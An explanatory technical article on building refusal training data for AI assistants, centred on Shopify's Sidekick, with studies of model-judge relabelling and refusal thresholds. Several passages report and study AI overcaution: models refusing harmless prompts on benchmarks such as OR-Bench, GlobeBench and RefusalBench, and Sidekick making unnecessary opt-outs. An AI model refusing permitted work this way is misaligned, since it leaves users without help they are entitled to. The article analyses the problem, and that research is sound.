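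Filtering by this measure can also remove useful contrasts. "Find customers who are in Iceland" scores 8/11, or about 0.73, against the doctors request. If a developer were also generating answerable controls, the filter would drop one of these two requests, even though they need opposite responses. Comparing only requests with the same label would avoid this.

### Disagreement about the reasons

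Von Recum and colleagues used their human-labelled refusals to test how well people and classifiers could identify the reasons for refusal. GPT-4o first suggested labels for all 8,650 refusals, then one of eight annotators checked each refusal and corrected its labels where necessary. About 72% received a single label, though GPT-4o's suggestions may have influenced this.

Four annotators then labelled 501 of the refusals independently, without seeing earlier labels. All four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more categories between them. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.67 that von Recum and colleagues considered sufficient. The researchers had chosen unusual refusals for this set, so a random sample would probably have produced more agreement.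 Still, the synthetic data has only one label per example, which makes the categories look more distinct than they are.

They then trained two classifiers on the synthetic data and compared them with general-purpose models on the refusals that all four people had labelled:

| Classifier | Agreed with the majority label |
|---|---|
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 52.5% |
| Mistral Large | 52.1% |
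| GPT-4o | 51.1% |
| BERT, a small language model | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0% |

The best classifier cost about half a cent per 1,000 refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o, and matched at least one of the four annotators 78% of the time. That match rate is decent evidence that the generated examples resemble real refusals in some useful way. But BERT assigned too many refusals to "facts missing from the training data", and von Recum and colleagues suspect that the synthetic examples in that category were too generic.

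These classifiers identify the reason for a refusal. An assistant has the harder task of deciding whether a request deserves one, which the classifiers don't do. Von Recum and colleagues deliberately left that judgement out of their study and did not train an assistant on the data, so the results don't show whether 104,000 generated refusals would make an assistant better at refusing.

### Effects on models

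Maini and colleagues trained small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on generated refusals. They added the dialogues during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. All the models later received ordinary safety training, which included other refusals, and then further training on maths problems, which tends to undo some of the safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after all this training. From the third row on, each row adds one kind of data to the row above.

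| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts | 20.0% |

The refusal dialogues reduced successful attacks by 8.5 percentage points. The model had already been trained on the rewritten text, so the dialogues alone might have had a larger or smaller effect. In the second row, removing harmful text made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Shopify's filter may have had a similar effect on how Sidekick responds to impossible requests.

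Saxer and colleagues put generated examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training on them. They used Llama 3.3 70B to turn questions into database queries. Their 80 questions cover eight types, with ten questions of each. Given written rules about when not to answer, the model flagged only 37% of the unanswerable questions. Adding both answerable and unanswerable examples worked best, raising this to almost 80%. The unanswerable examples did not hurt performance on a separate set of answerable questions.

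Answerable examples alone helped slightly more than unanswerable ones alone, with averages of 49% and 43%. This fits poorly with PRACTIQ's suggestion that a prompt full of answerable examples encourages a model to query missing columns. The rules in Saxer and colleagues' prompt may explain the difference.

The 80% figure is probably too high for new questions. For each test question, Saxer and colleagues took the most similar unanswerable examples from the other 79, which GPT-4o had written from the same two prompts, so the model could have learned to recognize the style. The model caught nearly all the questions about missing columns, half of those about missing values, and at most 30% of those in which several columns could fit. Each type had ten questions, so one question changes its rate by ten percentage points.

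### Questions that only some models can answer

Knowledge refusals need a different procedure because the right response depends on the model. A generator can write "Who composed this opera?", but only some models will answer it correctly. The developer has to test the questions on the model that will be trained, check its answers, and write refusals only for the questions it gets wrong.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model questions with known answers, once each. If the model's answer matched the known one, they added "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training example. Otherwise, they added "I am unsure". They also tried replacing the answer entirely with an expression of uncertainty.

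Asking once is a noisy test, since a model that gets a question right half the time receives its label by the toss of a coin. R-Tuning also has a version that asks ten times and needs no known answers to choose the labels. It measures how much the responses vary using their entropy,

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten responses that gave answer j. Ten identical answers give u = 0, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. The most uncertain half of the questions get "I am unsure". This tends to treat a mistake that the model makes every time as knowledge, and it labels half the questions as uncertain however much the model knows.

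*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta generated refusals for questions that Llama 3 consistently got wrong. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about a passage from its own training data and answered it several times without the passage. It then checked the answers against the passage for correctness and informativeness. If they were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal to use instead. The passage contains the correct answer, so nobody has to write one. But the same model writes the question, answers it and grades the answers, so it could repeat the same misunderstanding at each stage.

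Even when the correct answers are available, the developer has to decide how often a model must answer a question correctly for the question to count as known. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama 2 7B each trivia question ten times. In their main experiments, a question counted as known only if all ten answers were correct, and every other question got the same one-sentence refusal. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing this test, and so a 65% chance of becoming a refusal example. If five correct answers were enough to pass, its chance of becoming a refusal example would be below 0.1%.

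Fine-tuning on this data taught the model to refuse most of the questions it couldn't answer, but also some that it could. Cheng and colleagues reduced these false refusals with preference training. They used the model's own correct answers as the preferred responses to questions it knew, and its wrong answers as the rejected responses to questions it didn't know.

### When the labels go out of date

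An "I don't know" label applies only to the model as it was when tested. A more capable model may know the answer, so a developer who reuses the old dataset will train it to refuse questions it could have answered. A capability refusal, such as the one for the doctors request, doesn't have this problem.

The labels can go out of date during the fine-tuning they are meant for. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then tested it again on the rest. Its accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had been getting right less than half the time. That figure includes even small improvements, such as from 10% to 12%, so far fewer than 69% of the labels had become wrong. Even so, they report that labelling by correctness alone reduced correct answers on one set of trivia questions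 from 45% to 29%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that very similar questions often received opposite labels, which makes it hard for a model to learn the difference. To fix this, they first fine-tune the model in a trial round and discard "I don't know" examples for questions on which it improved. From the remaining examples, they keep the refusals where the model's answers varied most and the correct answers where they varied least. This removes many doubtful labels but requires testing the model twice before the real training.

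*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed labels by repeating the test throughout reinforcement learning. For each question, the model generates a group of answers. If at least one is correct, correct answers score 1, while wrong answers and refusals both score −1. If none is correct, refusals score 1 and wrong answers score −1. At first, training rewards only correct answers on part of the data, because otherwise the model can start refusing everything before it has learned what it can answer.

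The table compares this with other methods for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Google searches. "Fixed rewards" is reinforcement learning that scores a correct answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1 for every question.

| Method | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Fixed rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
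| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gives the most correct answers but also more wrong ones than training with fixed rewards, so the better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The methods differed more on multiple-choice science questions, which none of the models had trained on. The R-Tuning model refused 88% of them, although the untrained model got 82% right. The KARL model refused 9% and got 80% right.

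Gao and colleagues define a known question much more leniently than Cheng and colleagues, whose definition is strict. With groups of ten responses, a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of counting as known, and the model would lose points for refusing it. This leniency may be acceptable for trivia but not for medical advice.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds training data from the model's internal beliefs, not just its answers, to reduce both false refusals and made-up answers. The labels in this data would presumably also need updating for each new model.

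*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to systems that retrieve documents before they answer. It labels questions for an answer or a refusal based on what the model and the retrieved documents provide together, rather than on the model alone. A better search engine could therefore make the labels wrong even if the model stayed the same.

A developer who needs both knowledge and policy refusals will probably have to build the two sets separately, and the order of training can affect the results. Son and colleagues used Zhu and colleagues' method to train models on knowledge refusals, and a separate dataset to train them on safety refusals. When the models were trained on safety refusals first, they refused harmful requests well but lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. When they were trained on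 knowledge refusals first, they learned both kinds of refusal and largely kept their other abilities.

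## Relabelling the production corpus with model judges

Shopify combined these approaches by having people label a small seed set and then using language models to extend those labels to its existing log. This keeps the merchants' own wording and costs far less than labelling tens of thousands of requests by hand, but it works only if the models don't all make the same mistakes.

### The seed set and the direct merge

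Shopify worked with Toloka's annotators to put together roughly 600 standard queries and 602 refusal annotations. It doesn't explain where the requests came from. The annotators may have invented them, in which case the seed set reflects their habits, or taken them from conversations with merchants. Shopify says "the same query" appeared in both the seed set and the log, which suggests at least some were real.

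The engineers first tried the obvious thing, which was to add the seed set to the production examples and fine-tune on everything. Shopify reports limited improvement, unstable training and worse queries, and blames the similar requests with opposite labels. The fine-tuning loss explains why these do harm. Suppose a request appears once with a query and once with a refusal, and treat these as the only two possible responses. If the model refuses with probability p, the two examples together have a loss of

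−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The best the model can do is toss a coin. If the log contains nine near-copies of the request with queries and the seed set has one with a refusal, the best p is 0.1. The log could therefore outvote the annotators wherever the two sets overlapped, and they were most likely to overlap on requests that look answerable.

Shopify chose to have the whole corpus relabelled rather than trust the human label in every conflict. Trusting the human label is easy for exact duplicates, but for similar requests somebody has to decide how similar they must be, and "customers in Iceland" is quite close to "customers who are doctors". This approach would also miss every silent failure with no counterpart in the seed set.

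### Four judges and four categories

The judges were four frontier language models, which Shopify doesn't name. Each judge's prompt included representative seed requests with the annotators' labels, so that the judge would follow the annotators' view of what is impossible rather than its own assumptions about the database. Shopify calls this calibration, though it involved no further training. Each judge then assessed the requests independently, and a label changed only if all four reached the same decision for consistent reasons. Shopify doesn't explain how it compared the reasons, but the simplest way would be to check that the judges chose the same category.

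The judges' categories were the four situations described at the start: more context needed, missing capability, wrong skill, and ambiguous. There must also be a fifth, unlisted category for requests that the skill can answer as they stand, since these make up most of the log. The process in Shopify's diagram first removes ambiguous requests. It then turns the unsolvable ones into refusal examples and checks whether the original labels on the solvable ones were right.

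Shopify insists that the categories be mutually exclusive, because overlaps make judges disagree. If two categories fit a request equally well and each of four judges picks one at random, all four agree only one time in eight. A unanimity rule would drop the request the other seven times, even though every judge may have given a defensible answer.

As defined, the categories do overlap. Take "Make a segment of my top ten customers":

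- It is **ambiguous**, because "top" could refer to spending or to the number of orders.
- It needs a **missing capability**, because a segment rule tests each customer separately and has no obvious way to rank them.
- It belongs to **another skill**, because analytics can produce a ranking.
- It needs **more context**, because the planner could look up how much the tenth-biggest spender has spent, and the segmentation skill could use that amount as a threshold.

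A fixed order of questions would settle this case. If every judge checks for ambiguity first, as the diagram implies, the merchant gets a clarifying question. But if she had asked for her "top ten customers by spending", three categories would still fit, each leading to a different response, and Shopify doesn't publish a rule for choosing among them. Von Recum and colleagues allowed several labels per refusal because more than one category can fit, but judges who must agree unanimously need a way to pick one.

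### Agreement with the seed set

Shopify reports that the judges predicted the seed labels with nearly 90% accuracy, and that Cohen's kappa was above 0.75 for all four. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's concern, as McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, explains, was that people who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. The formula is

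κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Here is an invented judge on a seed set of 1,200:

| | Annotators: answer | Annotators: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: answer | 540 | 60 |
| Judge: refuse | 60 | 540 |

The two agree on 1,080 of the 1,200 requests, so pₒ is 0.9. Each gives half the requests one label and half the other, so pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

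With two labels and an evenly split seed set, pₑ is always 0.5, so a kappa of 0.75 is equivalent to an accuracy of 87.5%. Shopify's two figures may therefore report the same measurement twice, unless it scored the judges on the separate categories. Shopify also doesn't say whether it left out the seed examples that were in the judges' prompts. Including them would have inflated both figures a little.

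Neither figure carries over directly to the log. In the invented log of 100,000 requests, only 3,000 are unanswerable. A judge that labels 90% of each kind correctly still has a pₒ of 0.9, but pₑ rises to about 0.85 because nearly all the requests are answerable, and κ falls to 0.32. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balanced Accuracy* that κ can fall towards zero when one class is rare, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) mentions refusal labels as a case where this happens. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging the judge's accuracy on each class, which gives 90% for both the seed set and the log.

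That is a fairer way to compare judges, but it obscures how many wrong refusal labels this judge would produce on the log. It would mark 12,400 requests for refusal, of which 9,700 would be answerable. A developer who relied on a single judge of this quality would therefore get a refusal set that was mostly wrong.

### How much unanimity helps

If four judges are each 90% accurate and err independently, all four are right on 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of requests and all four are wrong on 0.1⁴ = 0.01%. They disagree on the remaining 34%. Of the labels all four agree on, about one in 6,500 is wrong.

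Now suppose that 5% of requests fool all four judges at once. The judges err independently on the rest, just often enough to keep each one's overall accuracy at 90%. Each judge is then right on 94.7% of the remaining requests, and all four are right on 0.95 × 0.947⁴ = 76.5% of all requests. They are unanimous on 81.5% of requests, and about 6% of the accepted labels are wrong. An accepted label is about 400 times as likely to be wrong as it would be if all the judges' errors were independent. The judges also agree more often than independent judges would, which a developer could mistake for a sign of accurate labels.

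The refusal labels fare much worse than the average. This table applies each arrangement to the invented log:

| | Correct refusal labels | Answerable requests labelled "refuse" | Share of refusal labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2,700 | 9,700 | 78% |
| Four independent judges | 1,968 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Four judges with shared errors | 2,296 | 4,851 | 68% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that shared errors are as common among answerable requests as among unanswerable ones. Most logged requests are easy, and four frontier models are unlikely to all wrongly conclude, for example, that Shopify can't find customers by city. If shared errors affected only 0.5% of answerable requests, about 17% of the refusal labels would be wrong. But shared errors still almost entirely determine how well the rule meets Shopify's stated priority, which was to avoid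 mislabelling legitimate requests even if that meant missing some valid refusals.

### Evidence on shared errors

Judges share errors, and a rate like 5% is plausible. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.98% if their errors had been independent.

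Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The test is harder than Shopify's, because people also disagreed on many of the pairs and each model was only about 68% accurate. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was 92.7% accurate and still equivalent to only two independent votes.

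Newer and more accurate models may have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each was 91–93% accurate, about the same as Shopify's judges on the seed set. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At that correlation, four judges would be worth about one and a half independent ones. In the invented example where 5% of requests fool every judge, the correlation is 0.47, between Kohli's figure and this one.

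Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as often as judges from the same provider. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but also that accurate models tended to share errors regardless of which company made the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a separate class of judge called decision models.

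Requiring the judges to agree on their reasons should help when all four are wrong for different reasons, but the evidence suggests that it helps less than one would hope. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. When Kohli had judges reason step by step before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

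A weaker judge might help more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. Suppose a developer added a small model as a fifth judge, and it was 66% accurate, like theirs, and made its mistakes independently. In the example with shared errors, it would veto a third of the correct labels and two-thirds of the wrong ones, cutting the share of wrong labels from about 6% to 3%. This looks worthwhile for a company with tens of thousands of requests to spare.

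Shopify's judges also had one source of shared error, and possibly a second, that these experiments don't include. All the judges learned from the same seed examples, and Shopify acknowledges that they inherit any errors in those examples. Such errors wouldn't lower the agreement scores, because the judges were scored against the same seed set. Shopify also doesn't say whether the judges could see each merchant's metafields. If they couldn't, all four would wrongly reject the same requests that depend on those fields.

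Counting the seed-set requests that all four judges got wrong would answer much of this, but Shopify doesn't report that count. If the judges' errors were independent, it would probably be zero out of 1,202; if they shared errors on 5% of requests, it would be about 60. The count is a better check than an average correlation, which can mislead. When Hossain and colleagues set up a test in which a subgroup of judges failed together, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

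### Filtering the data a second time

The success filter had already removed whatever the first judge rejected. Dropping the requests that the panel's judges label differently removes more, many of them borderline cases.

Suppose four-fifths of requests are easy, and each judge labels 98% of those correctly but only 58% of the hard ones. Their average accuracy is still 90%. All four judges agree on 92% of the easy requests but only 14% of the hard ones, so keeping only unanimous labels cuts the hard requests from 20% of the corpus to about 4%. More than a fifth of the hard requests that remain have the wrong label. The model then trains on a corpus that looks cleaner and easier than its real traffic, and a test set drawn from the same corpus would be easier too.

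Disagreement between judges isn't quite the same as difficulty, however. *PADMÉ* (2026) describes filtering pairs of responses with language-model judges and comparing the results with ratings from three people. The filters tended to discard pairs on which the people disagreed, but the people were not significantly more confident about the pairs that remained. So some hard cases get through, provided people mostly agree about them. A refusal dataset filtered this way loses the cases on which reasonable people differ, and for those it may be better to have no label than a forced one.

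Shopify gives three accounts of what happens to a disputed request. In one, the system filters it out. In another, a person should decide. In the third, a label changes only if the judges are unanimous, which could mean that a disputed request keeps its old label. Of the 1,200 silent failures in the invented log, four independent judges would correctly relabel about 787. The other 413 or so would be dropped, sent to a person, or left in the training set as examples of writing a query for an impossible request. They would most likely be dropped, because that is what happens to disputed examples in Shopify's fuller description of the process.

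Shopify doesn't report how many requests it dropped or relabelled. For comparison, *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which a language-model filter removed 34.5% of the examples before the response generator was trained. Filtering improved how well the system found and cited documents, but made no significant difference to the helpfulness or correctness of its responses. The filter checked labels, but people created the ones for missing knowledge because the developers thought this required an understanding of operations. Those labels are the nearest equivalent to capability refusals, which Shopify used its panel to label.

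After each release, the judges label new kinds of request from merchants' use of the improved model, and Shopify adds the accepted ones to the corpus for the next round. If the judges keep the same blind spots, repeating the process won't expose them, and any kind of request they always disagree on will be left out every time. Shopify also plans new rounds of human annotation for the gaps it finds, which would help as long as someone reviews the disputed requests.

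### Results

Shopify reports that the segmentation skill's evaluation score rose from 0.619 for the production model, which had no refusals in its training data, to 0.798 for the model trained on the curated corpus. Its engineers also compared two ways of fine-tuning from the same starting point. The direct merge had a pass rate of 0.762, and curation had a pass rate of 0.798.

If these numbers are on the same scale, adding refusals accounts for 0.143 of the 0.179 gain, or about 80%, and the judges account for the remaining 0.036. Shopify warns that part of the larger gain comes simply from adding refusal data. But if the direct merge delivered about 80% of that gain, it is odd to call it a limited improvement.

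The starting points may explain this. Shopify notes that both strategies in the second comparison began from a "refusal-aware base", so the model had presumably already learned something about refusing. The merge that scored 0.762 may not be the disappointing first attempt, whose score Shopify doesn't give. In that case, the 80% figure is meaningless, and the only clean result is the difference of 3.6 percentage points between the two strategies.

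That difference, if real, would be useful because it means about 15% fewer failures. But Shopify doesn't state how many requests it tested, so the difference may be due to chance. If each model were tested on a separate sample, each sample would need about 1,000 requests for a gap this size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Testing both models on the same requests would probably require fewer. Shopify also says that curation made training more stable and improved token prediction accuracy, but gives no figures. Removing contradictory examples would automatically improve token prediction somewhat, because no model can match two opposite labels for the same request.

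Finally, the engineers checked the model's refusals by hand and found a "refusal accuracy" of 86.3% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. Shopify defines neither term and gives no number of requests, no ratio of answerable to unanswerable ones, and no matching figures for the direct merge. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, and taking the false positive rate as the share of answerable requests that the model refused, "refusal accuracy" could mean three different things:

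| What the 86.3% measures | Share of unanswerable requests refused |
|---|---|
| Unanswerable requests that the model refused | 86% |
| All decisions that were correct | 77% |
| Refusals that were correct | 29% |

The first reading is the most natural. It would mean that the model still answered about one in seven requests that it should have refused. Under the third reading, it would have answered most of them.

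## How many refusals to train on, and the cost of refusing too much

On the most natural reading of Shopify's figures, its model refused 86.3% of unanswerable requests and wrongly refused 4.6% of answerable ones. Merchants mostly ask for things that Sidekick can do, so even at these rates, wrong refusals may outnumber correct ones.

### What a balanced set hides

Here is what those two rates produce for every 1,000 requests, depending on how many are unanswerable:

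| Unanswerable | Correct refusals | Missed refusals | False refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 432 | 68 | 23 | 95% |
| 10% | 86 | 14 | 41 | 68% |
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 45 | 28% |

The table assumes that both rates stay the same whatever the mix of answerable and unanswerable requests, and that real requests are as hard to classify as the ones Shopify tested. If Shopify's test contained many borderline requests, the real rate of false refusals could be lower. Shopify doesn't publish what share of Sidekick's requests is unanswerable, so the 2% and 10% are guesses.

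Correct and false refusals are equally common when about 5% of requests are unanswerable. Below that rate, a model that never refused would make fewer mistakes. At 2%, it would miss 20 refusals per 1,000 requests, while the model that refuses would make 48 errors, counting both missed and false refusals. That isn't a good reason to stop refusing, because a merchant can see a false refusal but not a missed one. At 2%, the refusing model is better if a missed refusal does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a false one.

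A balanced training set causes a related problem. Shopify's seed set was about half refusals, and a model fine-tuned on such a set learns, in effect, that half of all requests deserve one. If t is the share of unanswerable requests in training and s is their share in real traffic, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

real odds = training odds × [s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)]

Suppose the model gives a request a 90% chance of being unanswerable, or odds of 9 to 1. With t = 50% and s = 2%, the real odds are 9 to 49, or a chance of about 16%. A clear case is still very likely to be unanswerable after the correction, with its chance falling from 99.9% to 95%. The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate for its training mix and that the training examples of each kind resemble real requests of that kind.

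One solution is to match the real share of refusals, but if that share is 2%, a dataset with 1,000 refusals would also need 49,000 answerable examples. A developer with a smaller log would have to discard some refusals, which would remove some of the variety the model needs.

### Experiments with the share

In an early experiment on policy refusals, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*) fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from people's attempts to get a model to misbehave. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals.

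Even 100 examples made the models less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the training mix, the smaller LLaMA model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

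Later experiments make it hard to name a safe percentage of refusals to train on. For example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. This raised the model's refusal rate on such requests from 9% to 85%, but it also raised its rate of false refusals on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%.

But training on more refusals doesn't always cause more false refusals. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, increased the number of safety examples from 600 to 1,800 without including any harmless requests. Unsafe responses fell from 2.75% to 0.70%, while false refusals stayed between 11% and 13%. More refusals don't always make a model safer, either. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into training on maths problems and generally found that safer models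 refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, though, adding more data made the models less safe. With another, a small amount made them much safer, but a larger amount sometimes undid part of the gain.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests that refusals spread because each training step on one also raises the probability of refusing requests that the model represents similarly. Learning to refuse a question about killing a person can therefore make the model more likely to refuse one about killing weeds. This over-refusal appeared early in fine-tuning, which suggests that training for less time won't be enough to prevent it.

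All of these experiments used policy refusals. The closest evidence on capability refusals is Ross and colleagues' tool-use experiment, in which supervised refusal examples also made the model too cautious about calling tools. Nobody seems to have varied the share of capability refusals for a database assistant, so a developer would have to try several mixes and test each on realistic traffic.

### False refusals in current models

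XSTest has 450 prompts, pairing harmless ones with unsafe ones that look similar. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the leading models. It can still detect a bad round of fine-tuning, as the jump from 2% to 74% shows.

OR-Bench is larger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes about 80,000 prompts, with one set that is sensitive but harmless and another that is toxic. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often six models refused the 1,319 harmless prompts in its hard subset:

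| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% |

These prompts are hard by design, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse in everyday use. The figure for Opus 5 also combines blocks by a separate classifier (17.4% of the prompts) with refusals by the model itself (another 6.2%). About three-quarters of the refusals would therefore remain even if Anthropic retrained the model never to refuse a harmless prompt.

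Filters of this kind can also get in the way of ordinary testing. Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, and the newer Opus 5.5 refused 41%. Anthropic gave its restrictions on cyber content as the reason for over 99% of the refusals by Claude models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Opus 5.5 choices between a gamble and a sure option. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Opus 5 refused none of these requests, so a newer model isn't necessarily less prone to false refusals.

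In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 12 benign biology prompts in 92% of attempts, which is clearly too often. But a low refusal rate isn't necessarily good either. Mistral Large 3 refused in fewer than 1% of attempts on the full set, which also included borderline prompts, and some of those may have deserved a refusal.

Sidekick's false refusals are of a different kind, because merchants rarely ask for anything that sounds dangerous. Toloka later named unnecessary opt-outs and choosing the wrong tool as the two main failures that lowered quality in Sidekick's segmentation and analytics skills.

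Toloka gives no counts. It also doesn't say whether these models had trained on Shopify's refusal examples, so the opt-outs could equally be left over from the earlier reward that favored opting out. Either way, XSTest and OR-Bench would not have caught them. To catch them, a developer needs a set of answerable requests from the product itself, including follow-ups to requests the assistant has already handled.

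### Harmless requests that look refusable

When adding ordinary examples to reduce false refusals, the choice of examples can matter more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the cues in harmful training requests that a model comes to associate with refusing, and built harmless requests around the same cues. 248 of these requests gave a better balance between safety and false refusals than about 22,000 generic instructions.

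Li and colleagues generate such look-alikes with several models working in a loop:

1. A generator rewrites a mildly sensitive but harmless request so that it sounds riskier.
2. A guard model, trained to flag unsafe content, checks the new version. If the guard isn't alarmed, the generator tries again.
3. If the guard flags the request, a judge decides whether it is really harmful. If so, the generator gets the judge's reason and revises the request.
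4. Once a request alarms the guard but satisfies the judge, a response writer answers the harmless part and avoids or redirects the rest.

The judge is instructed to accept, for example, a question about the easiest way to get sued for defamation, and to reject a request for help convincing elderly neighbours that health supplements will guarantee a return on their retirement savings. A professional annotator checked 200 of the finished requests and approved 91%.

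To test the mix, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on three sets of 2,400 examples. The rates are averages over several outside benchmarks:

| Training examples | Unsafe responses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2% | 56% |
| Half harmful, half look-alikes | 4% | 28% |
| Look-alikes only | 27% | 18% |

The even mix halves false refusals with a small loss of safety. It did much better on Li and colleagues' own validation set, where adding 1,200 look-alikes to 1,200 harmful requests cut false refusals from 12% to 1.4%. But the same loop produced the look-alikes for both training and validation, so the model had already seen many similar ones. The 28% is a better guide to what a developer could expect.

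An even mix makes sense here, despite the problem with balanced sets, because the harmful and harmless requests resemble each other. The model can't do well by refusing anything that sounds alarming, so it has to learn what separates the two. It could still refuse too often in real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer.

For a database assistant, the look-alikes are answerable requests that share words or schemas with unanswerable ones. "Find customers tagged 'doctor'" pairs well with the doctors request because the merchant presumably uses that tag. A generator could write many of these, and a person or model could check each one by writing a query for it.

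### Setting the threshold after training

A developer who doesn't know what share of real requests will be unanswerable can decide after training how readily the model should refuse. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues begin every training response with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and the other for all other responses. The system then refuses a new request if the model gives the refusal token a probability above a threshold T.

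Suppose a model is trained on an even split and used where 2% of requests are unanswerable. Under the earlier correction, when the model gives a 98% probability that a request is unanswerable, the real chance is 50%. T should therefore be 0.98 if both kinds of error are equally bad. Jain and colleagues warn that the probabilities may not be well calibrated, so it is safer to try a range of thresholds on a sample with realistic proportions. If the model still caught 86.3% of unanswerable requests at the 2% rate, it could wrongly refuse no more than 1.8% of answerable ones for at least half its refusals to be correct.

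Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, and moving the threshold changed the rates of both correct and false refusals as intended. They also stress the value of including borderline requests that the model should answer, even if there are only a tenth as many of them as refusals. Better examples can reduce both missed refusals and false ones, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

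They also tried a separate token for each of five reasons for refusing. Suppressing one token mostly didn't affect refusals for the other reasons, except with requests that treat the model as a person. Separate tokens would suit a developer who wants strict policy refusals but fewer refusals over missing data.

Another option is to use a separate detector to block unanswerable questions, rather than training the model that writes the queries to refuse them. LatentRefusal reads a model's internal activations and blocks any question whose estimated chance of being answerable falls below a threshold. Ren and colleagues train it on about 300 examples in 10 minutes, and it adds about 2 milliseconds per request. The underlying model doesn't change, so it writes queries as well as before. Averaged over four benchmarks, the detector's F1 score was about 88.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 88.8% with Qwen3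 8B, compared with 83.2% for asking DeepSeek's model whether each question was answerable.

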